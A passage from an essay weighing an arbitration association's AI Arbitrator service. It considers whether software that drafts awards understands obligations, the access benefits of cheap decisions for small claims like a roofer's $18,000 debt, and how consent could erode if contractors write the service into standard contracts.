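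But the historian and the meat-eater have owed other things to other people all their lives, and they may draw on that experience when they reason about someone else's norms. An AI system has no such experience, or at least none in which it had anything to lose. It is still an open question whether it can learn enough from what people have written about their obligations. Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about a similar question in 1976. The association's service can't settle it, because a system could draft a good award whether or not it had learned enough. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* is suitably careful when it describes the software, putting words such as "analyses" and "evaluates" in quotation marks and warning about the risks of anthropomorphising AI.

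### The case for cheaper decisions

The roofer may care only about getting her $18,000, and a lawyer and a hearing could use up much of it. National Law Review lists one potential advantage of the service as better access for low-value disputes that might otherwise cost too much to arbitrate. If her realistic alternative is to write off the debt, a cheap decision that is usually right would leave her better off, whether or not the software that drafted it understands anything.

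This is a strong argument, but it is about results, so it needs figures comparing the service with a human arbitrator who decides from the same documents without the software. If the drafts led to as few mistakes for less money, the objection that software doesn't understand would matter much less in practice in disputes like this one. The contractor would still have a fair complaint if it lost for reasons that no one had thought through. An arbitrator can address that complaint by working out for herself why the text message was enough, but this takes time and reduces the saving.

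Consent also makes it easier to accept a process whose accuracy nobody outside the association can check. At present both sides have to opt in, and either can insist on an ordinary arbitration by refusing. Consent would mean less if large contractors began to write the AI Arbitrator into their standard contracts, because a roofer who needs the job will usually sign whatever contract comes with it.
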